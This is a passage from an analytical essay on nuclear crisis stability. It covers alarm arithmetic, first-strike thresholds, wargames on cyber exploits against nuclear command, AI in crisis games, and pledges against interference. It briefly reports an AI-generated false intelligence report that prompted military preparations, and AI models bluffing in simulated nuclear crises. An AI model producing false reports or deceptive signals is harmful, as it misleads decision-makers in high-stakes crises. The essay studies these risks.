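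Multiplying the ratios works only if the signals do not share a cause of error. Suppose two equally good sensors, each certain to detect a real attack, both raise an alarm. If their false alarms are independent, the second alarm raises the chance of a real attack from 4.8% to 71%. If half of each sensor's false alarms come from one intruder who sets off both, the chance rises only to about 9%. If all of them do, the second alarm adds no information. A video might also come from the intruder who caused the alarm, and it would then not help confirm the attack.

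A report that reaches many offices is still only one source. In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the American military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The military began making plans in response. According to Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, the report was false and its producers had used AI. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, adds that an analyst at Special Operations Command had generated it with a language model, and that forces prepared to intercept the ship. Biddle thinks the episode could have led to human extinction, but that would have taken many more mistakes. Neither account describes a deliberate deception. The episode shows that a single false report can prompt military preparations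 when people already expect bad news.

The starting estimate matters a great deal for the same reason. If the two states were already fighting and the leader put the chance of a nuclear attack that day at 1 in 10, one alarm would raise it to 85%. War also gives intruders and forgers more reason to act, so the leader should give an alarm less weight than in peacetime, but may be too frightened to do so.

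### When striking would cost less than waiting

Let *F* be the loss a state expects if it strikes first, *S* its loss if the enemy strikes first, and *p* the chance that an attack is coming. A state that strikes first expects to lose *F* whether or not the enemy was going to attack, because the enemy retaliates either way. A state that waits loses *S* if the attack comes and nothing if it does not, so its expected loss is *p* × *S*. A leader who wants the smallest expected loss should therefore strike only if *F* is less than *p* × *S*, that is, only if *p* is greater than *F*/*S*.

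Suppose *F* is 80 and *S* is 100, because striking first would destroy some of the enemy's weapons but far from all of them. The threshold is then 80%. If a flaw in the state's command network would make an enemy strike more damaging and raise *S* to 110, the threshold falls to 73%. If instead the state has an exploit that would blunt the enemy's retaliation and cut *F* to 15, the threshold falls to 15%.

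| What the leader has seen | Chance of attack | Strike at a threshold of 80%? | At 73%, with a vulnerable command network? | At 15%, with an exploit against the enemy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm only | 4.8% | No | No | No |
| Alarm and video, allowing for forgery | 20% | No | No | Yes |
| Alarm and video, ignoring forgery | 96% | Yes | Yes | Yes |

With these numbers, fear for one's own command network is a weak reason to fire first. To lower the threshold to 20% by raising *S* alone, the flaw would have to make an enemy first strike four times as bad (*S* = 400). Confidence in disabling the enemy's weapons has a far larger effect. A leader with the exploit would strike at a 20% chance of attack, so a deepfake could lead him to start a war even if he properly accounted for the possibility that it was fake.

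That result depends on the exploit's reliability, because *F* averages the loss over success and failure. If success would cut the loss to 5 and failure would leave it at 80, *F* falls to 15 only if the exploit has about an 87% chance of working. With a 50% chance, *F* is 42.5 and the threshold is about 43%, so the leader should wait at 20%.

The formula fits preemption better than launch under attack. Once enemy missiles are in flight, firing back cannot stop them, so the state suffers almost as much whether it fires or not. Let *A* be its loss if it fires during a real attack. The loss from firing on a false alarm is still *F*, because doing so starts a war. The threshold becomes *F*/(*F* + *S* − *A*). With *F* at 80, *S* at 100 and *A* at 95, the leader should be 94% sure the attack is real before firing. With these values, launch under attack requires the most certainty of any option,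 even though it leaves the least time to check the warning.

### Reciprocal fear

So far this section has treated the enemy's intentions as a fixed number, but the enemy is making the same calculation. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, written for the RAND Corporation, the economist Thomas Schelling (1958) described a householder who goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both might prefer that the burglar just leave, but each may shoot because he fears that the other, equally afraid, is about to shoot.

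Schelling asked whether such fears could multiply a small initial chance of attack into a large one, and whether this could happen even to two rational players who understood their predicament. Suppose each of two governments thinks there is a 4% chance that the other will attack for reasons of its own. Each percentage point in one government's estimate then adds half a point to the other's, because a frightened government is more likely to strike. The 4% adds 2 points, which add 1 more, and so on until both estimates settle at 8%. If each point adds 0.8 of a point instead, they settle at 20%, which is above the 15% threshold even though neither government wants war more than it did before.

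Rational governments would fall into this spiral only if they were unsure of each other's thresholds for striking. If both had thresholds of 80%, and each knew this about the other, a 4% fear of attack would give neither a reason to strike. Neither would then have more to fear from the other, so both estimates would stay at 4%.

Secret exploits create that doubt. A government that has found intruders in its networks cannot rule out that its rival has a disarming exploit and a threshold of 15%, so it may fear a strike even from a rival that has no such exploit. If it disperses missiles or loosens controls out of fear, the rival may notice and begin to worry too. Reassuring one government should also give the other less to fear, but only if the first government believes the message.

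### What the arithmetic leaves out

In the model, a leader decides only once, but a real leader can often wait for more information. In the American case, ground radars should pick up missiles some minutes after the satellites do. If radars that would detect 95% of real attacks detect nothing, a leader who put the probability of an attack at 4.8% after the first alarm should lower it to about 0.25%. Waiting those minutes is therefore very useful, unless an intruder has blinded the radars, in which case the lack of a detection is not evidence against an attack.

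Submarines are represented badly too. Enemy submarines keep *F* high even if an exploit works on land, and a state's own submarines make an attack on it less likely, which should lower *p*. In 1960, Americans already saw forces that could survive an attack as a protection against deception. Schelling's *Meteors, Mischief, and War* discussed accidents, false alarms and deliberate mischief as possible causes of nuclear war, and an Air Force magazine reprinted it with an introduction that called for "a force that can survive".

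*F* leaves out the people whom a first strike would kill in the other country. Moral restraint would raise the threshold, perhaps so far that no warning could reach it, but research on judgement suggests that this restraint may weaken as the number of victims grows. *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026) describes a survey of nearly 3,000 American adults about an imaginary ground war with Iran, in which a nuclear strike on a city would end the war sooner and save American troops. Support for the strike was 31.6% among respondents told that it would kill 100,000 civilians and 27.6% among those told that it would kill two million. Slovic, a psychologist, calls this "psychic numbing", meaning that feelings do not keep pace with the number of victims.

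When respondents then saw both strikes side by side, support for the larger one fell to 5.1%, but support for using some nuclear weapon rose to 40%. The smaller strike now looked moderate by comparison. The respondents were members of the public with time to think, answering questions about a country without nuclear weapons, so the survey is weak evidence of how a leader would respond to a warning of attack. It does give reason to doubt that accurate casualty figures would restrain a leader.

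Slovic and Lin's larger concern is that AI delivers warnings, images and interpretations faster than officials can digest them. In their example, AI correctly detects mobile missile launchers on the move, and a worried official interprets the movement as possible preparation for an attack, which may be wrong. To apply Bayes' rule, the official would need to ask how often launchers move when no attack is coming, and whether ten alarming reports all come from one source. An overloaded official has no time to ask, and skipping either question makes *p* too high. In an earlier chapter, Slovic and Lin (2020) warned that fast, intuitive reactions may be the worst way to make nuclear decisions. They have proposed formal decision procedures as one remedy, according to Arithmetic of Compassion's *The Effects of Psychological Biases and Social Media on Nuclear War Decisions*. Such a procedure could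 force officials to ask those questions if they had time to follow it.

Leaders may also not try to minimise expected loss. Durkalec and colleagues expect anger, humiliation and fear to affect any calculation. They also cite evidence that people take bigger risks to avoid a loss than to make an equal gain. In the model, a first strike is the near-certain loss and waiting is the gamble, so this tendency should favour waiting. But a leader who is losing a conventional war, and expects to lose power or his life as a result, may see a first strike as a gamble to avoid certain defeat.

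Finally, a first strike depends on the same command network that the leader has stopped trusting, so an order to strike first might not reach the crews either. If it reached only half of them, the strike would leave more enemy weapons intact and still bring retaliation, so *F* would rise along with *S*. If the flaw raised *S* from 100 to 110 and *F* from 80 to 90, the threshold would rise slightly, to 82%. A compromised network is a reason to fire early only if it still works and the leader expects it to fail soon. A leader might believe this after finding an intruder who has not yet done any damage.

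## What wargames and experiments found

Whether leaders would fire early out of fear for their command network depends partly on human behaviour, and there are no historical cases to study. Researchers have therefore asked people to play governments in that position.

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) describes the most direct test, a wargame that 580 people played in 115 teams between May 2018 and May 2020. Sessions were held at the US Naval War College, Sandia National Laboratories and Stanford, in Norway and Argentina, among other places, and finally online. The researchers compared three predictions. If doubt about a command network makes its owners afraid, teams with vulnerable networks should strike first. If doubt makes them cautious, those teams should hold back. If the main danger is the confidence that a cyber exploit gives its holders, teams with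 an exploit should be the most aggressive.

### Two crises and four kinds of team

Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of "Our State". Its neighbour, "Other State", was equally strong, and both could deliver nuclear weapons from land, sea and air. In scenario 1, Other State provokes an uprising in a semi-autonomous region of Our State, declares that it now rules the region, and threatens to defend its gains by any means, "including the nuclear option". In scenario 2, Other State invades and mobilises its nuclear forces, and the organisers tell the teams that Other State is considering using nuclear weapons preemptively.

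Every team also received two handouts. One covered whether Our State had a cyber exploit against Other State's NC3. Teams with the exploit read that it had "a high probability of success" and would stop Other State from launching nuclear attacks for an unknown length of time. The other covered whether Our State's NC3 had a cyber vulnerability. Teams with the vulnerability read that Other State had a similar exploit and thought it would probably work, and that it was unclear how to fix the flaw.

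The organisers assigned the four possible combinations at random. Each team then wrote a plan and ticked any of sixteen listed actions, and each player filled in a survey.

No team chose a nuclear attack in scenario 1. In scenario 2, 9% of teams did, and all of them had an exploit.

| What the team had | Teams in scenario 2 | Nuclear alert in scenario 1 | Cyberattack on Other State's NC3 in scenario 2 | Nuclear attack in scenario 2 |
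|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit and vulnerability | 26 | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Exploit only | 24 | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Vulnerability only | 23 | 28% | Just over 30%, counting both groups without an exploit | 0% |
| Neither | 24 | 28% | Just over 30%, as above | 0% |

In scenario 2, 81% of teams put their nuclear forces on alert. Almost 90% of the teams with an exploit did so, while the teams with only a vulnerability were the least likely to do so.

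Teams used exploits more often as the crisis worsened. Of the teams that had an exploit but were not vulnerable themselves, 45% used it in scenario 1 and 82% in scenario 2. Teams that were also vulnerable were about half as likely to use theirs in scenario 1, apparently because some feared a similar attack in return, but they no longer held back in scenario 2. The players' most common reason for using the exploit was to limit Other State's ability to launch a nuclear attack. Many also thought it less likely to escalate the crisis than other options, partly because it was covert.

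In scenario 2, 43 teams described a counterforce campaign in their written plans. Twenty planned to use only a cyberattack on NC3, and 19 planned to combine one with other means, such as air strikes on nuclear weapons. The other four planned no cyberattack, and none of them had an exploit. One exploit-only team planned to disable Other State's nuclear command, destroy its nuclear weapons with conventional attacks, retake the lost territory and force a surrender.

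No team's plan cited fear about its own network as a reason for using nuclear weapons. Among players whose teams had only a vulnerability, 60% in scenario 1 and 48% in scenario 2 said that it made them more restrained about nuclear use. Some were restrained less by prudence than by doubt that their weapons would work. One player wrote that "we didn't think we'd be able to" use them.

However, many teams reacted to a vulnerability by giving up some control over their weapons. One team in scenario 1 gave lower commanders authority to retaliate after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on NC3, and planned to tell Other State. This policy resembles North Korea's 2022 law. Another vulnerable team wanted to announce that every nuclear site, including submarines, could launch on its own authority if Our State came under nuclear attack or lost the war. The teams hoped these announcements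 would make Other State less confident in its exploit.

### How much weight the results can bear

These percentages come from small groups. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* reports team counts that put nuclear use at five exploit-only teams (21%) and about three teams with both an exploit and a vulnerability (11%). If one fewer team in the first group and one more in the second had used nuclear weapons, the figures would have been 17% and 15%. The game therefore provides little evidence that a vulnerability made teams with an exploit more careful about nuclear use.

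The evidence for a difference between teams with and without an exploit is much stronger. All eight teams that used nuclear weapons were among the 50 teams, out of 97, that had an exploit. If exploits made no difference, the chance that all eight would fall in that group would be about one in 270.

The evidence that vulnerable teams do not strike first is weaker. None of the 23 teams with only a vulnerability used nuclear weapons, but even if the true rate were 12%, there would be about a one in twenty chance of seeing no cases among 23 teams. The result counts against a large effect of fear but does not rule out a small one, which would still matter a great deal when the outcome is nuclear war.

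The handouts deliberately described the worst case. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that such a powerful exploit is unlikely unless the target's network is highly centralised and has few backups. They reasoned that if even this exploit had little effect, more realistic ones would have less. This strengthens the finding about vulnerability, because teams still did not strike first, but it weakens the finding about exploits, because teams may have believed what the organisers told them. A real cabinet could question the record of the agency making such a claim.

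The researchers attributed the teams' faith in their exploits to overconfidence. Teams trusted their own exploit but often played down the enemy's, and some planned to patch a flaw they had no way to find. About 15 of the 47 teams without an exploit planned a cyberattack on Other State's NC3 even though they had read that they had no access to it.

This evidence is good but not conclusive. The handouts were not quite symmetrical, because vulnerable teams read only that Other State thought its exploit would work. The list of sixteen actions also included a cyberattack on nuclear command, which may have given teams the idea.

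Predelegation and automation were not on that list, so teams thought of them unprompted. This makes their choice more striking, but also makes the behaviour hard to measure. Schneider and colleagues do not report how many teams chose these options, or how much more often vulnerable teams did so than others.

Nobody played Other State, and each team made only one plan per scenario. Many players wrote down how they would react to particular responses from Other State, but the game could not show what happens when the victim of an exploit discovers it, which may be the most dangerous moment. The organisers never told players that missiles were incoming, so the results concern preemption, not launch under attack.

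Our State and Other State were also a relatively safe pair by Gartzke and Lindsay's reasoning, because they were evenly matched and had nuclear forces at sea. A government with a few missiles at known sites might find a vulnerability much more alarming. When the researchers asked players how they would have behaved against a stronger or weaker rival, at least 40% said they would have used cyber operations more.

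Few of the players had advised a national leader. More than half had at least fifteen years of professional experience, but only 16% described themselves as nuclear experts, and 71% were American. Their teams also decided collectively, whereas an American president's advisers have no power to overrule a launch order. One player reported being "overruled and impeached as head of executive for pushing to use nuclear arsenal".

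The game still supports two inferences. In a severe crisis, people who believe they can disable a rival's nuclear command will probably try, and some will go on to riskier attacks. Most people who learn of a flaw in their own command network will not fire first in response, at least if their country has varied and survivable forces. The turn to predelegation is a plausible third finding, but it needs a proper count.

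The low rate of nuclear use is harder to apply to real crises. Rautenbach (2025) notes in *Play to prevent* that Proud Prophet, a 1983 American wargame, ended in a simulated nuclear exchange that shocked its participants. He argues for experimental games because researchers can simplify them, change one thing at a time and run them often enough to compare results. But simplifying them also removes some of the confusion and exhaustion that might push real leaders towards a launch.

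### Whether cyber operations escalate a crisis

Most other research on how people react to cyber operations also finds restraint. Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider reported in 2019 that Americans in a survey experiment were less willing to support retaliation by force after a cyberattack than after other attacks of similar magnitude. The 2018 article *Frankly, the United States is under attack*, on the political science blog The Monkey Cage, describes games and a survey experiment in which people in a crisis tended to choose military, economic or diplomatic measures before cyber ones. Authoritarian governments turned to cyber measures 35% of the time, and democracies 18%.

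The Council on Foreign Relations' *What War Games Tell Us About the Use of Cyber Weapons in a Crisis* examines why American officials and senior leaders also showed restraint in Naval War College games held between 2011 and 2016. Each game had 150 to 200 players. The adversary, the severity of the crisis and the players changed from year to year, but the way players used cyber operations remained very consistent.

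In *What do we know about cyber escalation?*, Jensen and Valeriano (2019) conclude from simulations and surveys that cyber operations offer leaders an "offramp", a way to respond to a provocation without using military force. The Institute for Defense Analyses objects that this is an extrapolation, because the studies were not designed to test whether cyber operations calm a military crisis. In *How cyber operations can reduce escalation pressures*, Jensen, Valeriano and Whitt (2024) again found a calming effect, this time in an experimental wargame.

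Even a well-designed game cannot make up for the lack of real experience. The Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* points out that nobody has experience of cyber operations in a military crisis between two nuclear-armed equals. It advises policymakers to temper, or even abandon, the hope that such operations would provide a way out of a crisis.

Evidence about cyberattacks in general may also mislead a government that is considering one against nuclear command. Players in Schneider's game had an exploit against the system that let a nuclear-armed enemy retaliate, and they often described using it as a less escalatory option. That description fits the research on ordinary cyber operations, but a victim that tolerates an attack on a bank or a power company may not tolerate losing contact with its missiles. If officials read the research as showing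 that cyber operations are generally safe, they could become more willing to try one against nuclear command, where nobody has tested that conclusion.

Booth and Reddie (2026) used a newer game, Tantalus, to study whether threats can stop such attacks. *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?* reports the results of 394 games with 1,090 players. Each player chose an action, heard any threats from the other players, and could then change the choice before it took effect. This let the researchers observe successful deterrence, which is normally invisible because the deterred action never happens.

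Players planning a cyber operation backed down about as readily as those planning a conventional attack. Threats of cyber retaliation deterred players less than nuclear threats did. Players made threats much less often when they expected a cyber operation, as if they thought nothing would stop it.

Schneider's game doesn't necessarily contradict this, although 92% of the teams with both an exploit and a vulnerability used the exploit despite the risk of retaliation in kind. Nobody warned those teams against attacking NC3 in particular, and they risked a cyberattack, which is the weaker kind of threat in Tantalus. An explicit warning that an attack on nuclear command would bring a severe response might have restrained more of them, but neither game tested that.

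### A rival's AI and automated threats

Two further sets of experiments include AI, but as part of a state's own command system rather than as a tool for intruders. *Algorithmic Stability* describes two crisis games that CSIS ran in early 2023 for 29 players with at least ten years of national security experience. The players represented a nuclear-armed state whose ally was in a dispute with another nuclear power. Some players, chosen at random, learned how much AI their rival used in its military and government, and the others did not. Everything else was the same, and the organisers scripted the rival to escalate in each of three rounds.

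In the third round the rival attacked the players' intelligence satellites, early-warning radars and air bases with conventional weapons, and warned that it might use nuclear weapons. This is close to the attack on shared systems that Acton fears, yet both groups kept their responses below the nuclear level. CSIS found no significant difference between the groups in overall strategy or in how they judged the risk of nuclear escalation, but the players who did not know about their rival's AI chose a stronger conventional response in that round, and some of them argued for "escalating to de-escalate".

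These results are weak evidence either that AI changed players' choices or that it didn't. With about 14 players in each group, even a large difference would probably not have been statistically significant, such as 20% of one group and 50% of the other making a particular choice. CSIS also made at least six comparisons between the groups. If AI made no difference, six independent tests would produce at least one statistically significant result about a quarter of the time.

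The players' discussions may be more useful than the statistics. Some worried that cutting a rival's communications would leave its AI models giving advice based on outdated information, which could make its leaders more dangerous. Others looked for ways to "spoof and confuse" the AI tools the rival's leaders would use to analyse the crisis, hoping to gain an advantage without escalating. Like the teams that trusted their exploits, these experienced officials seem to have considered corrupting an enemy's information a fairly mild step.

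Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automating a nuclear threat makes it more persuasive. In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia, and Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. Some participants read that Putin would decide whether to launch, while others read that a computer would launch automatically if Russia's warning systems detected such an attack.

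The first experiment involved 800 members of the British public. Automating the nuclear threat raised their average estimate of the chance of Russian nuclear use by about 12 percentage points, and the share who strongly opposed crossing Putin's red line rose from 10.9% to 20%. The researchers repeated the experiment with about 1,060 people and milder wording. The automated threat again seemed more believable, but the effect on willingness to defy it was no longer statistically significant.

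They then asked 117 British members of parliament to consider both versions. The politicians were about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing the red line when the threat was automated, even though they put the chance of nuclear use at about 39% in both cases. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians were less sure of their estimate when a computer would decide, since nobody can bargain with it, and that backing down from an automated threat would have been easier to justify to voters. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), the researchers warn that states may be tempted to build such systems for coercion.

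The experiments give some support to the wargame teams that hoped to deter an attack by announcing an automatic response. But participants shown the automated threat read that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was switched on. A real government would have to convince its rival of this, and the rival might suspect a bluff. Members of the public also thought accidental nuclear use was more likely with automation, by about 13 points in the first experiment, although the politicians' answers did not differ significantly. The scenario did not include an intruder who could set off the automatic launch with false data.

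### The missing experiment on forged messages

None of these studies tested deepfakes. No published experiment appears to have given a forged message from a leader to people managing a simulated nuclear crisis, although a little-known or classified one may exist. Claims about how leaders would react to such a message therefore rest on evidence from hoaxes, reasoning, and research on other kinds of misleading information.

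The Institute for Security and Technology's exercise in Geneva in February 2026 came fairly close to testing AI-assisted intrusion and deepfake deception against nuclear command and control. Its players struggled to tell deception from technical failure, but the exercise had no comparison group, so it could not show how much difference deception made.

An undergraduate thesis summarised in *AI-nuclear integration* tested how people respond to misleading advice from an AI system. Participants faced a situation like that of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who decided in 1983 that a computer warning of American missiles was false. The thesis reports evidence of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. The result does not directly apply to deepfakes, because a person who trusts a machine's assessment may still be suspicious of a video.

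Other researchers have replaced the human players with AI models. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), three models played 21 nuclear crisis games against each other and against copies of themselves. In each turn, a model chose a public signal and a private action, and it could bluff by making the two differ. Such games are easy to repeat many times, but they show how the models behave, and a president might react to a rival's face and voice in ways that a language model does not.

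Researchers could feasibly test the effects of forgery on human players. They could give every team the same ambiguous alarm, then show some teams a video of the rival's leader declaring war and tell half of those teams that forged videos were circulating. Other teams could receive a genuine offer to stand down, to see whether the warning about forgeries made people reject it.

Nuclear use is rare even in games, which is the main obstacle to testing whether a forgery makes it more likely. If 9% of teams used nuclear weapons without seeing a forgery, researchers would need about 220 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 18% among teams that saw one. With five players per team, comparing two groups would take about 2,200 people.

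Surveys are cheaper than wargames but hold people's attention less well. When Schneider and colleagues compared an online version of their wargame with a survey about the same scenario, 97.5% of players and 73% of survey respondents answered questions about the scenario correctly.

Researchers could learn more from a small game by asking each player to estimate the chance of an attack before and after seeing the video. Players who knew that forgeries were common should change their estimates less than those who did not. If both groups changed their estimates equally, warning a leader about deepfakes would not be enough to prevent the leader from being misled.

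## Agreements not to interfere, and checks on a state's own systems

Governments can act before anyone runs those experiments. Two rivals could promise to stay out of each other's nuclear command networks. Each could also make its own network harder to corrupt and give its leaders less reason to hurry, whatever the other did.

### What a pledge would cover

A promise not to interfere could ban only attacks, meaning operations that block or alter data, or it could also ban spying. It could protect only dedicated nuclear systems, or also those shared with conventional forces.

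Perkovich, Levite and colleagues (2021), in *China-U.S. Cyber-Nuclear C3 Stability*, explore a pledge by China and the United States not to make any cyber intrusion into each other's "core" NC3, even to collect intelligence. The pledge would cover few systems, and both countries could still watch each other's forces by other means, such as satellites. The study, a joint project of the Carnegie Endowment and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, grew out of several years of meetings between American and Chinese experts.

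Acton proposed a norm that would protect more systems by ruling out "any form of cyber interference" with C3I, which includes networks that also serve conventional forces. It is unclear whether copying data without changing anything would count as "interference". Shared networks are included for a good reason, since Acton (2018) thought that cyber operations against them might be especially risky. But generals would then also be expected to avoid cyber interference with much of the equipment that an enemy uses to fight a conventional war.

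The joint study offers three ways to settle what counts as core, from the most ambitious to the least:

- Both governments agree on a general description. It might include command posts, warning satellites and radars, nuclear weapons, the links between them, and the power supplies that keep them running.
- Each government gives the other a list of systems that are off limits. If it keeps some systems off the list, it has to accept that the other side may enter them by mistake.
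- Neither government says what is core. One that finds an intruder in a vital system notifies the state it suspects, which must withdraw or give a reassuring explanation. If that state was not responsible, it could help to find out who was.

In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of signs of interference with their missile warning systems or related communications, if the interference could create a risk of nuclear war. The agreement gave each side a way to ask about an incident before assuming it was part of an attack, but it did not ban interference.

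A pledge could also apply only in peacetime and still offer some protection once a war began. An attack on an unfamiliar military system usually takes months or years of access to prepare, so a state that had kept the pledge would enter a war with fewer ways into its enemy's command network. This protection will weaken if AI lets attackers find and exploit flaws in such systems within days.

### The case for a pledge, and three objections

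The argument for a pledge has four premises:

1. Breaking into a rival's nuclear command could start a war that the intruder does not want.
2. The access is worth less to the intruder than avoiding that risk.
3. A pledge would make intrusions rarer, or make victims react more calmly.
4. A state that kept its promise would lose little if its rival cheated.

An intrusion could plausibly start an unwanted war if the victim mistook spying for preparation to attack. But nobody has measured this risk, and in Schneider's wargame, no team that had only a vulnerability fired first.

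A state that keeps its promise not to interfere can still search its own networks for intruders, and a rival that cheats gains no access it could not have had without the agreement. The complying state does give up intelligence and any exploit it might have used in a war. But Lindsay doubts that a disarming exploit would be reliable, which suggests that it is worth less than it seems.

The other two premises are harder to defend. Critics of a pledge argue that nobody could verify compliance, that intelligence agencies want the access, and that shared systems have no clear boundary.

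The joint study acknowledges that each side would find it extremely difficult to verify the other's restraint. Satellite photographs of silos and inspectors' counts of missiles cannot show that a foreign intelligence agency has stopped breaking into networks. The study's American participants doubted that China would keep a promise to stop.

A state can check its own network for intruders, but it will miss some and may blame the wrong state for others. Attackers who disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics reportedly planted clues in their software that pointed to North Korea, although investigators eventually traced the attack to Russia.

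Even without verification, a promise not to interfere gives officials and lawyers inside a government grounds to question an operation before it starts. It also lets a victim complain about an intrusion without having to prove that the intruder meant harm.

A pledge to stay out of command networks can make intrusions rarer but more alarming when they are found. Suppose that in a crisis a government sees a 2% chance that its rival is preparing to attack, and is certain that a rival with such plans would already be inside its command network. If a rival with no such plans would also be there half the time, just to spy, finding an intruder should raise the estimate only to about 4%. If a pledge cuts the chance of that routine spying from 50% to 5%, finding an intruder should raise the estimate to about 29%.

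If states mostly kept a pledge not to interfere, the remaining intrusions would be more frightening. A third party would also have a better way to provoke a conflict, by faking a violation. Any promise not to spy should therefore include a duty to notify the other side of apparent violations and to answer such notices.

An intelligence agency with access to a rival's nuclear command systems could learn whether the rival was preparing to launch, and few secrets are more valuable. A government that can see that no attack is coming may also stay calmer. A ban that covered only attacks would let agencies keep this access, but a state that found an intruder in its systems would still have to guess whether the intruder meant to spy or to attack.

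Governments may also overrate the value of this access because few officials see both its benefits and its risks. The joint study describes the people who run cyber operations and those who run nuclear command as separate, secretive communities that rarely talk to each other.

American participants in the study objected more to losing a weapon than to losing intelligence. They assumed that China would start any war, and they wanted to keep cyber means of limiting its ability to escalate with missiles. Chinese participants generally welcomed a pledge. They said it would reduce the pressure on China to build more nuclear weapons and keep them on higher alert. They also doubted that China could attack American systems as effectively, so China would have been giving up less.

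The United States would probably want something in return. The study separately suggests that China could reassure the United States that it will not mount warheads on its missiles, delegate launch authority or practise launching on warning. In 2021, China might have offered this assurance in exchange for a pledge. That would be harder now if, as Bahney and Péczeli write, China is already moving towards launch under attack.

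*Boundaries.* It is hard to decide which systems a non-interference agreement should cover, because some serve more than nuclear command. A power station may supply both a missile base and a city, and a satellite may carry both nuclear orders and ordinary military traffic. A general description that covered everything nuclear command depends on would put much of a country's infrastructure off limits. A precise list would avoid this, but it would show an enemy what to attack if the agreement failed. Notifying the other side when an intrusion is found requires no list, although each notice reveals that the victim has caught the intruder and that the system matters.

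A narrower promise might avoid the problem. The joint study suggests protecting important satellites whether they serve nuclear forces, conventional forces or both, so that nobody has to distinguish between them. One version would forbid spoofing (sending false signals) but allow jamming (drowning out real ones). This would not prevent the attack on warning satellites in Acton's main scenario, but it would forbid one way of causing a false warning.

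A ban on falsifying warning data seems the most realistic place to start. Intelligence agencies would lose little, because they can read a network without planting false data in it. A state also seldom gains by making a nuclear-armed rival see missiles that do not exist. It could gain by using false data to hide a real attack, but no pledge would restrain a government that had already decided on nuclear war.

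The study also considered a promise by each country to control hackers who act on its orders, work from its territory or use tools it developed. The Americans were keener on this than the Chinese, who doubted that it was feasible. The spread of AI attack tools has since made such a promise harder to keep, because a government cannot supervise everyone who downloads them.

### What a state can do alone

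Perkovich and Levite (2021) argue in *How Cyber Ops Increase the Risk of Accidental Nuclear War* that China and the United States can each act without waiting for the other. Steps a state takes alone avoid the problem of verification, but each has a drawback.

A fail-safe review is a comprehensive, independent and periodic check that nuclear weapons and the systems around them are as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. The United States held one in the early 1990s, led by former UN ambassador Jeane Kirkpatrick. It led to coded locks on missile submarines, whose crews could previously fire without a code from outside. In December 2021 Congress ordered a new review of nuclear weapons, the warning system, and nuclear command, control and communications (NC3).

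In September 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* called for a new generation of fail-safe reviews in every nuclear-armed state to take account of AI. Earlier reviews could assume that systems behave largely as their designers intended, that engineers can test them adequately, and that human judgement is central to decisions. The article argues that all three assumptions may no longer hold. AI tools for intelligence analysis and decision support can shape how leaders interpret a warning even if no machine has authority to launch.

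This concern already applies in the United States. The head of STRATCOM said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission because they help it analyse vast streams of data, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). A useful review would test what such tools show their users after an intruder has fed them false data. It would also check whether the same AI model interprets both satellite and radar data, because a shared model would mean the two sources were no longer independent.

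Reviewers with the right knowledge will be hard to find. The Nuclear Threat Initiative notes that the people who build advanced AI generally do not understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear operators do not understand AI. A thorough review also has to get past the secrecy barriers around each part of the system. Its report would list the worst flaws in one place, making it a valuable target for spies. And since AI models change every few months, a review may be out of date before officials act on it.

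The joint study distinguishes robustness (keeping an attacker out) from resilience (recovering quickly after an attack). Isolating a nuclear network adds robustness, while spare command posts, communication channels and power supplies add resilience. Both cost money. An isolated network is also slower to patch, and every extra link has to be defended.

How much these improvements strain relations with a rival depends on what the rival thinks they are for. One Chinese participant considered isolation, backups and safer supply chains acceptable, but said China would see any resilience effort aimed at offsetting Chinese nuclear capability as a threat. A rival cannot tell from a backup command post alone whether it is meant for that purpose. A government could reduce suspicion by explaining the change in advance, but this would reveal something about the system to its rival.

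The study proposes that only leaders with the authority to order nuclear use should be able to approve an attack, including a cyberattack, on a rival's nuclear weapons or NC3. These leaders would also be responsible for attacks by their own cyber operators that they had not expressly authorised.

Before any cyber operation, reviewers would consider how other governments might react if they discovered it, whether its effects could spread, whether it was legal, who controlled it, and what intelligence would be lost if the other side found it. The American experts added that cyber and nuclear officials should rehearse such operations together to see which ones the Chinese might misread.

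Requiring senior approval slows operations, and an opportunity may pass while officials argue. It also removes a useful excuse, because if Beijing knew that only the US president could approve an attack on its nuclear command, it could not dismiss one as the work of an overeager unit.

Operators will ask for approval only if they know they are close to a nuclear system, and in a shared network they may not know. The approval rule should therefore cover spying as well as attacks, and apply to any network that might lead to nuclear command, even though senior leaders would then receive many more requests.

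*Changes to war plans.* Acton suggests making one senior official, such as the under secretary of defense for policy, responsible for managing the risk of inadvertent escalation across all military activities. War plans could then rely less on attacking C3I. His example is the Baltic states, where NATO keeps few troops and would have to send reinforcements. The United States would probably strike deep inside Russia, including at command systems, to give the reinforcements time to arrive. A larger force stationed there in peacetime would reduce the need for those strikes, but it would be expensive and Russia would find it provocative.

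Acton expects that attacks on shared systems would be less dangerous if the United States or Russia relied less on launch under attack.

A state that gives up launch under attack might lose some missiles in their silos. In the earlier example, firing during a real attack reduced a state's losses by only 5 points, while firing on a false alarm increased them by 80. With those values, giving up the option reduces expected losses unless a real attack is more than 16 times as likely as a launch on a false warning. For a state with a few missiles at known sites, firing in time might reduce losses by 40 points. Giving up the option would then reduce expected losses only if a mistaken launch were more than half as likely as a real attack.

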